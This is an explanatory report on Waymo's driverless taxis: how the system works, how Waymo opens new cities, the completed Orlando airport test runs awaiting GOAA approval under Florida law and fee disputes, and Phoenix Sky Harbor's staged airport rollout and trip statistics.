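# Waymo's Test Runs at Orlando International Airport and Its Plan for Toronto

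## How Waymo's driverless taxis work and how a new place is opened to them

Waymo is an American company that runs robotaxis, self-driving taxis that passengers hail by app and that have no one in the driver's seat. In November 2026 it announced that it had completed test runs to and from Orlando International Airport, which check the system on a route without paying passengers. It was still awaiting final approval from airport officials to launch there, according to WFTV's *Waymo completes test runs at Orlando International Airport* (2026). The day before that report, the Canadian motoring journalist Kuhn Von Kuhnenfeld described several driverless rides in Las Vegas in *À bord d’un Waymo à Las Vegas* (2026) and noted that Waymo aims to open in Toronto in 2028. How far readers can rely on either announcement depends on how the cars work and on what Waymo usually does before it opens in a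 new place.

### Ownership and size

Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns Waymo. Waymo has sold rides without a human driver since 2020, according to *A future of driverless rides draws closer* (Forster, 2026).

News reports disagree about how many places Waymo serves, so Waymo's own lists are a safer basis for a count. In May 2026, its help page *Service areas* listed eleven: the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Los Angeles, Miami, Nashville, Orlando, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, and (only through the Uber app) Austin and Atlanta. On 1 September, Waymo added Denver, San Diego and Tampa and put its total at 14 cities. Las Vegas followed later that month, bringing the total to 15. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) also gave 15 on 17 November. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), published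 the same day, attributed a figure of 13 "operating areas" to Waymo, which seems to conflict with the company's own announcements.

A Waymo spokesperson gave the latest public figure for rides, "over half a million trips each week", on 17 November. The statement is quoted in a machine-written analysis by FutureSearch, a forecasting site. Waymo had already announced 500,000 paid rides a week in late March, so the published figure has hardly changed in eight months, though the service has probably grown more than that. According to FutureSearch, the fleet grew from 3,871 vehicles in June to 4,488 in November, and the weekly distance without a human driver rose from about 3.9 million miles in the second quarter to 6 million by late November. The earlier mileage agrees with the 50 million miles a quarter in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Waymo's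 page for Toronto gives a lifetime total of over 450 million fully autonomous kilometres (about 280 million miles), meaning distance driven with no human in the driver's seat.

Distance driven is a poor measure of how many passengers Waymo carries. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses data from the California Public Utilities Commission, a state regulator, and finds that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger. The same data show about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California in September. If the national weekly total is close to half a million, roughly seven in ten rides take place in California.

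The fleet is also spread unevenly. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, cites Bloomberg estimates from around the start of September of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, and just over 50 in Orlando. Orlando's service area, the mapped zone within which passengers can board and get out, covered about 150 square kilometres, compared with more than 860 around San Francisco. Most of Waymo's experience therefore comes from outside Orlando, where it now wants to serve the airport.

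In September, Electrek, a news site on electric vehicles, reported that Waymo's stated goal was one million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. FutureSearch considers it highly improbable that Waymo will reach that goal.

### How the car drives

Waymo calls the sensors, computers and software that drive its cars the Waymo Driver. The company fits it to Jaguar SUVs, the Ojai (an electric van on a platform from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr) and the Hyundai Ioniq 5, which has been in testing since the summer of 2026.

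To map an area, Waymo employees first drive its streets manually in cars that carry the sensors. Waymo uses the recordings to build a detailed three-dimensional map of lanes, kerbs, crossings, signs and traffic lights. During a trip, the software compares sensor readings with this map to locate the car more precisely than satellite positioning can among tall buildings.

Three kinds of sensor detect what the map cannot hold. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses to find the shape and position of nearby objects, day or night. Cameras pick up lettering and colour, which the system needs to tell a red light from a green one. Radar uses radio waves to measure directly how fast an object is approaching or receding, and it works better than the other two in rain and fog. Waymo says that together the sensors cover the area all around the car out to 300 metres.

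The software then sorts these signals into categories such as cars, cyclists, pedestrians and cones, and estimates what each moving thing is likely to do over the next few seconds. Someone standing at a crossing might wait or step out, so the estimate has to allow for both. The software picks a path that keeps clear of the likely movements, obeys the traffic rules and makes progress towards the destination, then turns that path into steering, braking and acceleration. The cycle repeats many times a second, so a new reading can quickly correct a wrong guess.

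Waymo's system has had trouble when its maps go out of date. When a road crew closes a lane overnight, for example, the closure is not on the map and the software has to infer it from cones and signs. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Paoletto quotes the department's reason as "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". In one case three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame. According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), the cars also keep encountering other unexpected situations that they have no script to handle.

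When the Waymo Driver cannot make sense of a scene, it can contact Waymo's remote staff, called fleet response. They see the view from the car's cameras and can answer a question, such as whether a lane is closed, or suggest a way round an obstacle. Waymo says they do not drive the car remotely, and that the Waymo Driver controls the steering and brakes throughout and can reject a suggestion that conflicts with what the sensors show. Remote staff therefore cannot replace a safety driver, the employee who sits in the driver's seat during testing and can take over instantly, because they cannot catch a sudden mistake at speed. They help most with a car that has already stopped, though it may block someone's way while it waits for an answer. If advice is not enough, Waymo has to send a person to move the car.

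### The stages of opening a city

Waymo opens a city in a fairly regular order, starting with human drivers who map the streets. Toronto is at this stage. EconoTimes' *Ontario Clears Waymo for Toronto Robotaxi Testing Ahead of 2028 Goal* (2026) describes a plan to map the streets before any supervised road trials. Next, the car drives itself with a safety driver aboard, whom Waymo calls an autonomous specialist. Then the driver's seat is empty, but only employees may ride. Waymo later invites members of the public from an interest list in the app, and finally anyone who downloads the app can order a ride.

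A "test run" can take place at more than one of these stages, with a safety driver at the wheel or with nobody in the car. Runs in an empty car are much stronger evidence that it can drive itself, since nobody was there to step in. An announcement that test runs are complete does not by itself show which kind they were.

The stages come in the same order, but the pace varies a lot. In July 2026, Waymo said it would soon begin employee-only rides in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. Quartz (2026) noted that the company gave no specific timeline for public rides, but all four cities had them by the end of September. Waymo's posts show how long the invitation stage lasted in five cities that have completed it.

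| City | First invited riders | Open to everyone | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | February 2026 | 4 August 2026 | five to six months |
| Houston | February 2026 | 20 August 2026 | about six months |
| Nashville | April 2026 | 25 June 2026 | two to three months |
| San Diego | 1 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 | six weeks |
| Tampa | 1 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 | six weeks |

The dates for San Diego and Tampa come from Waymo's *From the road* (2026), which announced that both cities were open to everyone. Denver had taken its first invited riders on the same day as those two cities, but the October post did not include it. The invitation stage can be large. In Dallas, Waymo carried nearly 150,000 people before it dropped the invitation list.

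The shrinking gaps measure only the last step, after a company already has permission to carry the public, so they are not a forecast for Toronto. Waymo largely sets the pace of that step, and says it puts the Waymo Driver through a formal safety review before deployment on public roads. Earlier steps also require legal permission. In the United States, as Forster explains, the federal government oversees the design and manufacture of vehicles, while each state regulates how they operate on its roads. California requires three separate permits: one to test driverless cars, one to carry passengers during those tests, and one to charge fares.

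A service can also return to an earlier stage. Until November, Waymo offered freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. After the California order it paused them in all five areas, although the order applied only in that state. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California within the year. According to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026), testing with specialists aboard would continue, so the company has gone back from paid freeway rides to testing with safety drivers. The restriction has no end date and, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, stays in place until Waymo corrects the issues.

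### Why an airport is a separate step

Waymo may open a city to the public before it starts passenger service at the city's airport. When it let everyone in Nashville order a ride in June, it was still testing its cars at the airport and said only that it hoped to carry passengers there soon. In August, anyone could ride in Dallas, but Waymo was still running fully autonomous tests at the Dallas Love Field terminals.

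Part of the reason is legal, because an airport is property with its own operator, usually a public body. The Greater Orlando Aviation Authority (GOAA) runs Orlando International Airport (MCO). A state can allow driverless cars on its public roads without giving anyone the right to do business at a terminal. A company needs an airport permit for that, which is the operator's permission to test or carry passengers commercially on its property. Airports commonly charge taxi and ride-hailing companies a fee per trip. They also decide which kerb or garage level each kind of vehicle may use, how long it may stand there and where it waits between passengers. For robotaxis, the operator must also settle questions such as how an officer directing traffic gets a driverless car to move on, and who removes it if it stalls in front of the doors.

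Driving is also different at airports. In its 2022 post *Making air travel more convenient at Phoenix Sky Harbor Airport*, Waymo singled out other drivers' airport-specific habits and pedestrians with all kinds of luggage. A suitcase or loaded trolley changes a person's outline and hides part of the body, which makes the person harder for software to classify. At the kerb, cars stop in the second lane, pull out without much warning and let people out on the traffic side. The layout of terminal roads also changes whenever the airport builds something. The Californian findings on construction zones give some reason to watch how Waymo's cars handle these changes, although those incidents happened on freeways. In June 2026, after several years of airport trips, Waymo still listed airport service among its "more complex environments".

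Remote help is also less useful at a terminal than on a quiet suburban street, where a car that waits a minute for an answer delays only a few people. At a busy kerb, the same wait can hold up a whole lane.

Many airports are beside a freeway, and in August Waymo said it would soon test fully autonomous driving on freeways in Dallas to reach the airport efficiently. While Waymo's freeway pause lasts, passengers going to an airport have to take ordinary streets, which can make the trip much slower even where the airport has given its consent.

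### Pickup points

The app directs a robotaxi passenger to a pickup point, which may be a walk from where they are. The passenger cannot wave the car over or ring a driver to explain which door they are standing at. Waymo tells riders that it selects "the safest spots" for getting in and out. However, MediaPost's *Never Mind Peace, Give Waymo A Chance* (2026) describes riders who could not work out where the app was sending them and realised that the car was inside a parking lot only as it pulled away.

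On private property, the owner has a say in where Waymo picks up and drops off passengers. At Allegiant Stadium in Las Vegas, under a partnership Waymo announced in August 2026, its passengers have their own pickup and drop-off area, with signs leading to it. Airport arrangements vary more. When Waymo began paid airport trips in Phoenix in 2022, passengers boarded the cars at a station on the airport's train line and had to take the train between there and their terminal. Approval at MCO could mean pickup at the terminal door or something closer to that first Phoenix arrangement. WFTV's report on the test runs does not identify a pickup point.

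## Orlando: from street testing to the airport test runs

In a brief report on 9 November 2026, the Orlando television station WFTV said that Waymo had described its test runs at the airport as "successful" and was waiting for final approval. It added that the tests came weeks after Waymo had extended its service to several neighbourhoods, including College Park, Lake Como, Belle Isle and Pine Castle. The last two are close to the airport, so Waymo already had customers nearby when it announced the tests.

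WFTV did not report the number of trips, the routes or the dates of the tests. It also did not name a terminal, although MCO has two separate terminal buildings and handling the kerb at one does not show that a car can handle the other. Nor did it say whether a safety driver was aboard, what Waymo counted as a success, or when the airport might decide. Waymo called its runs at Dallas Love Field "fully autonomous", but described those at Nashville's airport only as "testing". The Orlando wording is closer to the Nashville post, so it is unsafe to assume that the driver's seat was empty.

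WFTV quoted nobody from GOAA, and the authority does not seem to have commented publicly on the tests since. Waymo is therefore the only source for the claims that the tests succeeded and that it now needs only the airport's approval.

By early December there was still no news of a decision from GOAA. Waymo, Uber, Tesla and the Florida Department of Transportation were due to speak at an industry conference in Orlando in the same week as the airport report, but WFTV's preview of the event, *Florida Automated Vehicles Summit explores autonomy at scale in Orlando* (2026), does not mention the airport. *Orlando is now one of just 8 cities to launch Waymo* (Greenberg, 2026) reported on 3 December that Waymo had begun to offer accounts for teenagers there.

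The word "final" suggests that GOAA had already agreed to something, perhaps the tests. It may also make the remaining step sound simpler than it is. The last phase of approval at San Francisco's airport began with selected passengers only, according to San Francisco International Airport's *Waymo Approved to Begin Passenger Service at SFO* (2026). If GOAA gives final approval, it could also start with a small group.

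### From the first test cars to 120 square miles

Waymo tested its cars on Orlando's streets for more than six months before launching its paid service to the public, according to WFTV's *Waymo driverless taxis launch in Orlando*, so testing must have begun by about August 2025. WFTV's *Autonomous taxi service Waymo begins touring Orlando’s streets*, which is undated, describes one of the first sightings, when a white Jaguar covered in sensors drove past a ribbon-cutting two days after Waymo announced it was coming to the city. "They go into a city and figure out how drivers drive, basically," Mayor Buddy Dyer said.

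In November 2025, Waymo announced in *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) that it would start driving without anyone at the wheel in Orlando "over the coming weeks". If Waymo kept to that plan, its cars drove this way in the city for at most about three months before members of the public could ride in them. Local opinion was mixed before public rides began. In a Government Technology preview, officials and other supporters expected fewer crashes and less congestion, while others were openly sceptical because of incidents elsewhere.

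Waymo's Orlando service started on Tuesday 24 February 2026, although Attractions Magazine's *Waymo in Orlando expands to 120 square miles, adds more attractions* (2026) puts the launch on Monday 23 February. WFTV reported that Waymo launched on a Tuesday, and Associated Press' *Waymo robotaxis coming to Orlando. Tampa is on list for future expansion* (2026), published on Wednesday 25 February, also has Waymo announcing its new cities on Tuesday. The local station WKMG covered the launch on 24 February in ClickOrlando's *Waymo self-driving cars officially launches Orlando service. Here’s what to know* (2026).

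Service in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio started on the same day. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) describes the launch as the company's first public opening in several cities at once. FOX 35 Orlando's *Waymo launches driverless ride service in Orlando* reported that Dyer took the first official ride in Orlando. Everyone else needed an invitation, and thousands of people were on the waiting list. The cars ran day and night in an area of just under 60 square miles, from the neighbourhoods west of downtown south along Interstate 4 and Florida's Turnpike.

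WFTV reported that Waymo's starting fleet was a few dozen cars, and MickeyBlog's *Autonomous Vehicles Have Arrived in Orlando* (2026) quotes Waymo spokesperson Mark Lewis as saying that invitations would prevent "10,000 people competing for just two dozen vehicles".

At the launch Waymo promised to open the service to everyone "later this year". It did so on 15 April, according to both its own list of announcements and Attractions Magazine. By then the company had carried more than 60,000 riders in Orlando, according to ClickOrlando's *Waymo expands driverless ride-hailing to all Orlando riders* (2026). That is about 1,200 a day, or 50 per car with only two dozen cars, so Waymo had probably enlarged the fleet.

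The invitation stage took seven weeks in Orlando, far less than in Dallas or Houston. Waymo can evidently move fast in Orlando when it controls the next step, but the airport has taken longer. More than eight months passed between the launch and the report of completed test runs.

On 27 October, Waymo announced its largest extension of the Orlando service area, part of an expansion in five cities that would take effect over the following week. It nearly doubled coverage on Orlando's east side and added more of downtown (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Attractions Magazine gives the new total as 120 square miles, 53 of them added in October, and lists City Hall, the Orlando Science Center and the Dr. Phillips Center for the Performing Arts among the new destinations.

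These figures don't quite match. Taking 53 from 120 leaves 67 square miles, but ClickOrlando still gave the area as 60 in April. Waymo may have extended the area slightly in between, or one of the numbers may be loosely rounded. Either way, the area roughly doubled between February and November. ClickOrlando's subheading also misstated the 60 square miles as a "60-mile radius", which would cover more than 11,000 square miles.

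It is less clear whether the fleet kept up. Around the start of September, Bloomberg estimated that Waymo had just over 50 cars in Orlando. If Waymo added none in October, each car would have well over two square miles to cover, and customers would probably wait longer. Flights arriving at MCO would add large, uneven demand at the edge of the service area, so Waymo could struggle to send enough cars there even with the airport's approval.

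### Early reports that Waymo already served the airport

People planning a trip to Orlando in February could have read that Waymo would drive them from the airport. *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Arrive in Orlando* (2026), from the Disney fan news site WDWNT, said the new service's map included Universal Orlando Resort, parts of Walt Disney World and the airport. Chip and Co's *Waymo Self Driving Cars Begin Rollout in Orlando* named the same three places but described coverage "near" them, and it described the prospect of rides from the airport to a hotel.

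Both were wrong about the airport. Waymo's launch announcement does not mention it. WFTV reported at the time that the company was still working with MCO to gain access, and Your Mileage May Vary's *Waymo Is Live in Orlando* said that airport trips were not part of the service. A Waymo representative told Attractions Magazine at the launch that MCO and Walt Disney World were "important expansion areas" for the future. The magazine's October update listed both as still outside the service area.

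The two fan sites may have seen the airport on a map and mistaken it for a destination. They listed the same three places in the same order, so the second report adds little support to the first. As far as the record shows, Waymo has never carried paying passengers to or from MCO, and the November tests were a step towards doing so for the first time.

### Surface streets, freeways and the way to MCO

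When the service opened, Waymo's cars in Orlando kept to surface streets. Lewis told WFTV that Waymo wanted to get those streets right first and then "move onto freeways and also work with the airport to gain access". Lewis also cited company data showing that Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

Lewis did not say that Waymo had to start driving on freeways before it could serve the airport, and cars can get there without them. Semoran Boulevard, a main road with traffic lights, runs south from the city to the airport's northern entrance, so Waymo could have made all its test runs on the type of road it already used every day in Orlando. From the hotels around International Drive, however, the quick way to MCO is the Beachline Expressway, a toll road that passes just north of the terminals. A car that has to avoid it will spend more time at traffic lights, which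 matters to passengers catching flights.

The freeway pause of November 2026 did not reduce service for Waymo's customers in Orlando, because the city was not one of the five areas where the company had been selling freeway rides. But if GOAA approved an airport service during the pause, Waymo would have to start it on surface streets, and a human driver using the Beachline would often be faster.

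Waymo's plan has changed since February, when Lewis spoke of freeways as the next step after surface streets. By November, the company had finished its airport runs but still offered no freeway rides in Orlando, so the airport may well come before freeways.

### What Florida law leaves to the airport

Section 316.85 of Florida's statutes allows fully autonomous vehicles on public roads with or without a human operator on board (Florida Senate, *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing*, 2024). Under traffic law, the automated driving system counts as the operator. Companies that run robotaxi networks must carry insurance and follow the state's ride-hailing law, except for provisions that make sense only for a human driver.

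Florida has no equivalent of California's three permits. The law firm Fisher Phillips found that after lawmakers loosened the rules in 2016, operators needed no further permit or licence from any state or local body. Orlando therefore had no licence to give or refuse, though it did cooperate with Waymo. Dyer said at the launch that the city had been working with the company "for several months".

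Subsection (6) of the statute also bars local governments from imposing any tax, fee, "for-hire vehicle requirement, or other requirement" on autonomous vehicles or the people who operate them. Orlando therefore could not make Waymo apply for a permit from the police division that handles permits and enforcement for other vehicles for hire. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando International Airport cracking down on unpermitted drivers picking up passengers* describes how small transport businesses asked the city to add officers to the division's staff of six.

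Airports get a fairly narrow exception. Under subsection (6), an airport may still charge "reasonable fees consistent with any fees charged to companies that provide similar services" and choose the places for "staging, pickup, or other similar operations". Staging is where cars wait between passengers. The exception contains no explicit right to turn a robotaxi company away.

How much this matters depends on GOAA's legal status. If it counts as a local government, the ban on any "other requirement" would seem to apply to it too. GOAA could still tell Waymo where to stop and what to pay, but would have trouble justifying an outright refusal.

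GOAA could answer that it also manages a property and has to keep its roads and kerbs working. The National Academies' *Accommodating Peer-to-Peer Carsharing at Airports* (2024) describes an airport permit as a general requirement for doing business at American airports, even for companies that another public body has already licensed. The Florida statute does not clearly abolish or protect that arrangement.

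Waymo says it is waiting for GOAA's consent, which is sensible even if it has a good legal argument that it doesn't need it. The statute lets the airport choose where Waymo's cars pick people up and where they wait, so GOAA can delay the service for a long time by not choosing.

It is also unclear who at GOAA would give the approval. WFTV referred to "airport officials", which could mean the authority's staff or its board. The board has voted on charges for ride-hailing companies before, so a service that needs a new charge may need the board's approval.

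### How GOAA treated Uber and Lyft

GOAA has faced a similar situation before. Until the summer of 2017, it allowed only Uber Select, the company's most expensive service, to pick up passengers at MCO. Then a state law put ride-hailing under statewide rules and, according to the local newspaper The Apopka Voice, forced the airport to admit all ride-hailing services. Just before the law took effect, GOAA's board approved a $5.80 charge per pickup, the highest at any airport in the country, while taxis paid $3.30.

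The airport was ready for Uber and Lyft on the first day. Positively Osceola (2017) described two pickup locations on the second-level kerb, outside baggage claim on the A and B sides of the main terminal, and an agreement that included technology for managing the cars. The state had decided to let the companies in, but GOAA still controlled the price and the pickup locations. No new law sets a date by which the airport must be ready for Waymo, so the speed of 2017 is a poor guide to how long the current decision will take.

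The charge rose to $7 per pickup in October 2023. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando International Airport to start charging higher fee for rideshare services* reported the increase and repeated the claim that the charge was the highest in the country. Orlando Weekly quoted a statement that the board had approved the increase in September 2022 and that there was no reason to bring it back to the board. Taxis paid $4 at the time, so ride-hailing companies paid 1.75 times the taxi rate, almost exactly the same ratio as in 2017.

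Uber argued that the difference broke the law. The 2017 act allows airports to charge reasonable pickup fees, but these must be "consistent" with what taxis pay. The news site Florida Politics reported in early 2024 that Uber wanted lawmakers to replace "consistent" with a stricter word, such as "same" or "identical". Uber paid $5 per pickup in Tampa and $2 in Miami, and said that MCO was the only airport in Florida where taxis paid a lower rate.

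Kevin Thibault, GOAA's chief executive, defended the fee in a letter to Uber. He wrote that Uber's trips at MCO had risen by 30% in a year, faster than the number of air passengers, and that it had 80% of the market for hired cars there, so the fee was plainly not driving it away. He also wrote that MCO charges only for pickups, while many airports charge in both directions, and that its fee was below the average for large airports once both directions were counted. The letter gave no source for that average, and a 2019 study for the city of Phoenix had found a combined national average of only $5.60. Uber's success is not a strong argument for the fee, because it shows only that customers would pay it, not that it is consistent with the fee for taxis.

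GOAA also argues that it may charge ride-hailing companies and taxis different rates because app rides are prearranged and taxi rides are on-demand. Lawmakers have tried to settle the dispute more than once. The Florida Senate's *SB 696* (2022) proposed a limit on the fees and would have stopped some airports from making access worse for ride-hailing companies. The Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2024) described a proposal aimed at GOAA's distinction, under which an airport could charge no more than its lowest taxi fee for a ride ordered within the hour before pickup.

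Waymo does not clearly fit either category. Its customers order through an app, as Uber's do, which suggests the higher rate. The ride-hailing law also uses the term "prearranged ride", which under the Florida Senate's *Transportation network companies* (2023) begins when a driver accepts a request through the app. But the statute on driverless cars calls a robotaxi service an "on-demand autonomous vehicle network", and Waymo could cite that phrase to ask for the taxi rate. GOAA could reply that the same sentence puts such networks under the ride-hailing law.

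Nobody has published the fee that Waymo would pay, and GOAA may have changed its rates since 2024. The old figures show that the category could greatly affect the price of a short trip. Waymo estimated at launch that a typical 15-minute ride would cost about $10, so a $7 charge would raise the price by about 70%. If GOAA still charges nothing for drop-offs, a ride to the airport would be noticeably cheaper than a ride back.

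### Fares, pickup points and driving in the city

In April, when anyone in Orlando could first order a Waymo, the WKMG reporter Alex Cook compared it with Uber. Cook rode in a Waymo from Icon Park, an entertainment complex on International Drive, to SeaWorld and took an Uber back. ClickOrlando gave these results:

| | Waymo | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Fare | $11.80 | $8.98 |
| Time | about 20 minutes | about the same |

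The Waymo ride cost $2.82 more than the Uber, a difference of nearly a third. A tip for the Uber driver would have narrowed the gap. This was one ride in each direction, and Waymo's price depends on demand as well as distance, so the comparison is weak evidence of the usual difference. It does suggest Waymo was not using low fares to attract riders.

Airport charges could change which ride is cheaper. If both rides had started at MCO with their basic fares unchanged, and GOAA had charged Waymo the $4 taxi rate and Uber $7, the Waymo would have cost $15.80 and the Uber $15.98. If GOAA had charged both $7, the Waymo would have cost $2.82 more than the Uber. Uber therefore has a good reason to watch which rate GOAA picks for Waymo.

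Cook found that the larger difference was where the cars would stop. Waymo passengers have to choose from the app's pickup points, while an Uber driver is more flexible. This would matter less at MCO than on a city street, because the airport already tells Uber and Lyft where to pick people up.

On the way back Cook asked the Uber driver about Waymo. "I hate them," the driver said, because they were doing the driver's job. That objection has the most weight at the airport. Uber accounted for 80% of hired-car trips from MCO in early 2024, so its drivers had the most to lose there, and some of them had already complained that the airport's fees cost them money.

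People have also complained about how Waymo's cars drive in the tourist district. In October, Attractions Magazine reported on several social media posts about Waymo cars around Universal Orlando. One described problems on a night of Universal's seasonal event, Halloween Horror Nights. Another appeared to show a Waymo entering a junction before its light had turned green. The magazine's editor, Dani Meyering, also saw one near International Drive that had stopped for a red light nearly two car lengths past the line.

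Waymo had not replied to the magazine's request for comment when it published the article on 27 October. Meyering's sighting is the strongest evidence, since the other reports rely on posts by people the magazine did not name. A handful of anecdotes cannot show how often the cars make such mistakes, and the article does not mention a crash. But the faults are relevant to an airport, because a car that stops two lengths too far forward may end up on a pedestrian crossing, and people cross terminal roads all day with suitcases and children. A crowded event night at Universal is also probably the closest that Waymo's current Orlando service comes to the conditions at a busy terminal kerb.

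### Tesla's arrival

Waymo was the only robotaxi service in Orlando for about five months. On 22 July 2026, WFTV's *Tesla Robotaxi launches in Orlando, bringing a new driverless ride option* (2026) reported that Tesla had started a driverless service in the city. Tesla had also introduced the service in Miami, Tampa, Dallas and Houston. Its cars navigate with cameras and onboard computers, while Waymo's also use lidar and radar.

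WFTV did not mention airport trips in its report on Tesla. But if Tesla wants to offer them, GOAA will have to deal with a second robotaxi company, and the state's rule on consistent fees would make it hard to charge the two companies very different amounts. Kerb space at the airport is also limited. GOAA may therefore prefer to write one set of rules for all robotaxis before it admits any, which could take longer than an agreement with Waymo alone.

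## Phoenix Sky Harbor: the first airport Waymo served

Waymo carried its first paying airport passengers at Phoenix Sky Harbor International Airport in November 2022. For more than a year its cars stopped only at stations on the PHX Sky Train, the free automated line to the terminals. Terminal service became available to anyone at any hour 27 months after Waymo's first test drives at the airport.

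### From the Sky Train station to the terminal kerb

Waymo began driving at the airport in May 2022 with safety drivers aboard. Waymo's *Cities, freeways, airports* (2022) describes a plan to offer rides between downtown Phoenix and the airport first to employees and then to "Trusted Testers", members of the public whom Waymo had selected. The cars would focus on the area around the Sky Train's 44th Street station, near where other ride-hailing services already stopped.

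The Trusted Testers' paid trips began in early November, still with an employee at the wheel as a safety driver. On 16 December, Waymo removed the safety driver and opened the service to everyone, according to Phoenix Sky Harbor (2022).

| Date | Where the cars stopped | Who could ride | Months since first tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 44th Street station | Employees, with a safety driver | 0 |
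| Early November 2022 | 44th Street station | Selected members of the public, with a safety driver | about 6 |
| 16 December 2022 | 44th Street station | Anyone, fully autonomous | 7 |
| May 2023 | 24th Street station added | Anyone | 12 |
| 14 December 2023 | Terminals 3 and 4, 10 pm to 6 am | Selected riders | 19 |
| By June 2024 | Terminals 3 and 4, all hours | Employees | 25 |
| 27 August 2024 | Terminals 3 and 4, all hours | Anyone | 27 |

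Waymo (2023) announced the second station as part of an expansion to 180 square miles of the Phoenix area. *Waymo begins curbside terminal service at Phoenix Sky Harbor Airport* (Queen Creek Sun Times) reported that the terminal service ran overnight. In *Waymo driverless vehicles starts overnight curbside service at Sky Harbor airport*, Ryan (2023) quotes Waymo as saying that it was still testing in a "very complex driving environment". By the time Waymo published *Largest autonomous ride hail territory in US now even larger* (2024), employees could use the service at the terminal kerbs at all hours. The Copper Courier (2024) reported that it opened to everyone in August.

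Waymo reached the stations in seven months. It then took another 20 months to offer full service at the terminals, although they are only about five minutes away by train. When it moved to the terminals, it again limited service to small groups of riders, even though the public had been using its driverless cars at the stations for a year.

Andrews (2024), in *Phoenix airport becomes first to offer 24-hour AV transport*, dates the airport's first autonomous service to December 2023, which is a year too late. If that date were right, Waymo would seem to have gone from its first airport passengers to full terminal service in eight months.

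### What Waymo expected to learn at an airport

At the November 2022 launch, Waymo named two airport lessons, luggage and other drivers' habits, which concern different parts of its software. The perception software, which identifies what the sensors have detected, has to recognise a pedestrian with a loaded trolley. Other drivers' habits affect prediction, because a driver who slows down beside a terminal may be about to stop or may still be looking for a relative.

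In its May 2022 post, Waymo said that its tools search the fleet's recordings for unusual interactions like these, and that engineers use them to train the perception, prediction and planning models. Waymo can also generate driving data in simulation, so one encounter with a family pushing an overloaded trolley could become the basis for many practice cases. The improved software would then go to cars in every city.

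At the airport, Waymo expected to draw on what its system had learned on San Francisco's busy streets and in the crowded shopping centres and on the fast roads of Phoenix's eastern suburbs. It also wanted to find out which of its safety checks apply everywhere and which depend on the setting. Waymo (2022) says the tests it runs before removing the safety driver include comparing how well the system and humans avoid crashes.

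This is a plausible account, but Waymo does not seem to have published any measurement of how much airport driving improved its system. For the first 19 months, its passengers also boarded at stations, where there is luggage but there are no double-parked cars outside arrivals. If the lessons do carry over, Waymo mainly had to check for local peculiarities at MCO and might have needed fairly few test runs.

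### The city as owner, and its rules

The City of Phoenix owns and operates Sky Harbor, so political support counted for more there than at an airport run by an independent authority. Mayor Kate Gallego arrived in a Waymo to open the driverless service in December 2022, and several council members praised it in the airport's announcement.

*Leading the way into an autonomous future* (Shelbrack, 2023) describes the preparation from the airport's perspective. Waymo and the city met regularly, Waymo showed airport staff around its facilities, and the airport's operations, police and fire teams received orientation training. Shelbrack ran the airport's public relations, so the article's favourable tone is unsurprising, but such training would help officers and firefighters deal with a driverless car.

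In Governing's *Making Way for Robotaxis* (2026), Mike O'Shaughnessy, the airport's deputy director for operations, recalled an early reaction to the cars: "I don't want them on my roadways. It's going to cause problems". He later became an advocate. The worry was reasonable because the airport has "only two ways in and two ways out", as he told Andrews, so a stalled car could cause trouble well beyond the kerb where it stopped.

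The airport's management presented the slow expansion as deliberate. When the overnight service began, aviation director Chad Makovsky said the station service had allowed the airport to "develop confidence in the technology", according to ABC15's *Waymo offering service to select riders as it tests Phoenix Sky Harbor*. An airport spokesperson told Andrews that the aim had been to raise the share of trips at the terminal kerbs gradually. The length of the Phoenix rollout therefore partly reflects the airport's caution and does not measure how long the software took to learn.

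Waymo has to follow the airport's kerb rules. According to Waymo's *Phoenix airport service*, a car may wait only four minutes at a terminal pickup. A passenger who orders while still waiting for a suitcase can easily miss the car.

There is no public figure for what Waymo pays the airport per trip. The airport lists autonomous trips among its "revenue" trips, which suggests that it collects a fee, and the rates for Uber and Lyft give some idea of the amount. City of Phoenix (2019) proposed charging ride-hailing companies $4 for each drop-off and $4 for each pickup, partly because the airport was collecting less from ground transport than similar airports. Uber and Lyft threatened to leave, but KTAR's *Here’s what new Uber, Lyft fees at Phoenix Sky Harbor mean* (2020) reported that they stayed when the fees took effect in May 2020 and that the charge would rise by 25 cents a year to $5 in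 2024.

The city had approved a lower fee of $2.80 for trips to or from a Sky Train station, according to AZ Big Media's *Phoenix City Council approves Sky Harbor ground transportation changes*. If the same schedule covered Waymo, its move to the terminals raised the fee for each trip. At $5 each way, a round trip to the airport would incur $10 in fees, compared with $7 in Orlando, where the 2023 charge applied only to pickups.

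### How many people use it

The airport publishes monthly counts. Phoenix Sky Harbor's *Monthly Commercial Ground Transportation Report* (2026) gives these totals:

| Period | Autonomous trips | Taxi trips | Ride-hailing trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (autonomous from October) | 1,609 | 372,058 | 4,213,070 |
| 2023 | 35,070 | 365,907 | 4,892,677 |
| 2024 | 169,904 | 339,022 | 5,328,921 |
| 2025 | 424,896 | 273,821 | 5,663,947 |
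| January to July 2026 | 227,490 | 138,467 | 3,458,862 |

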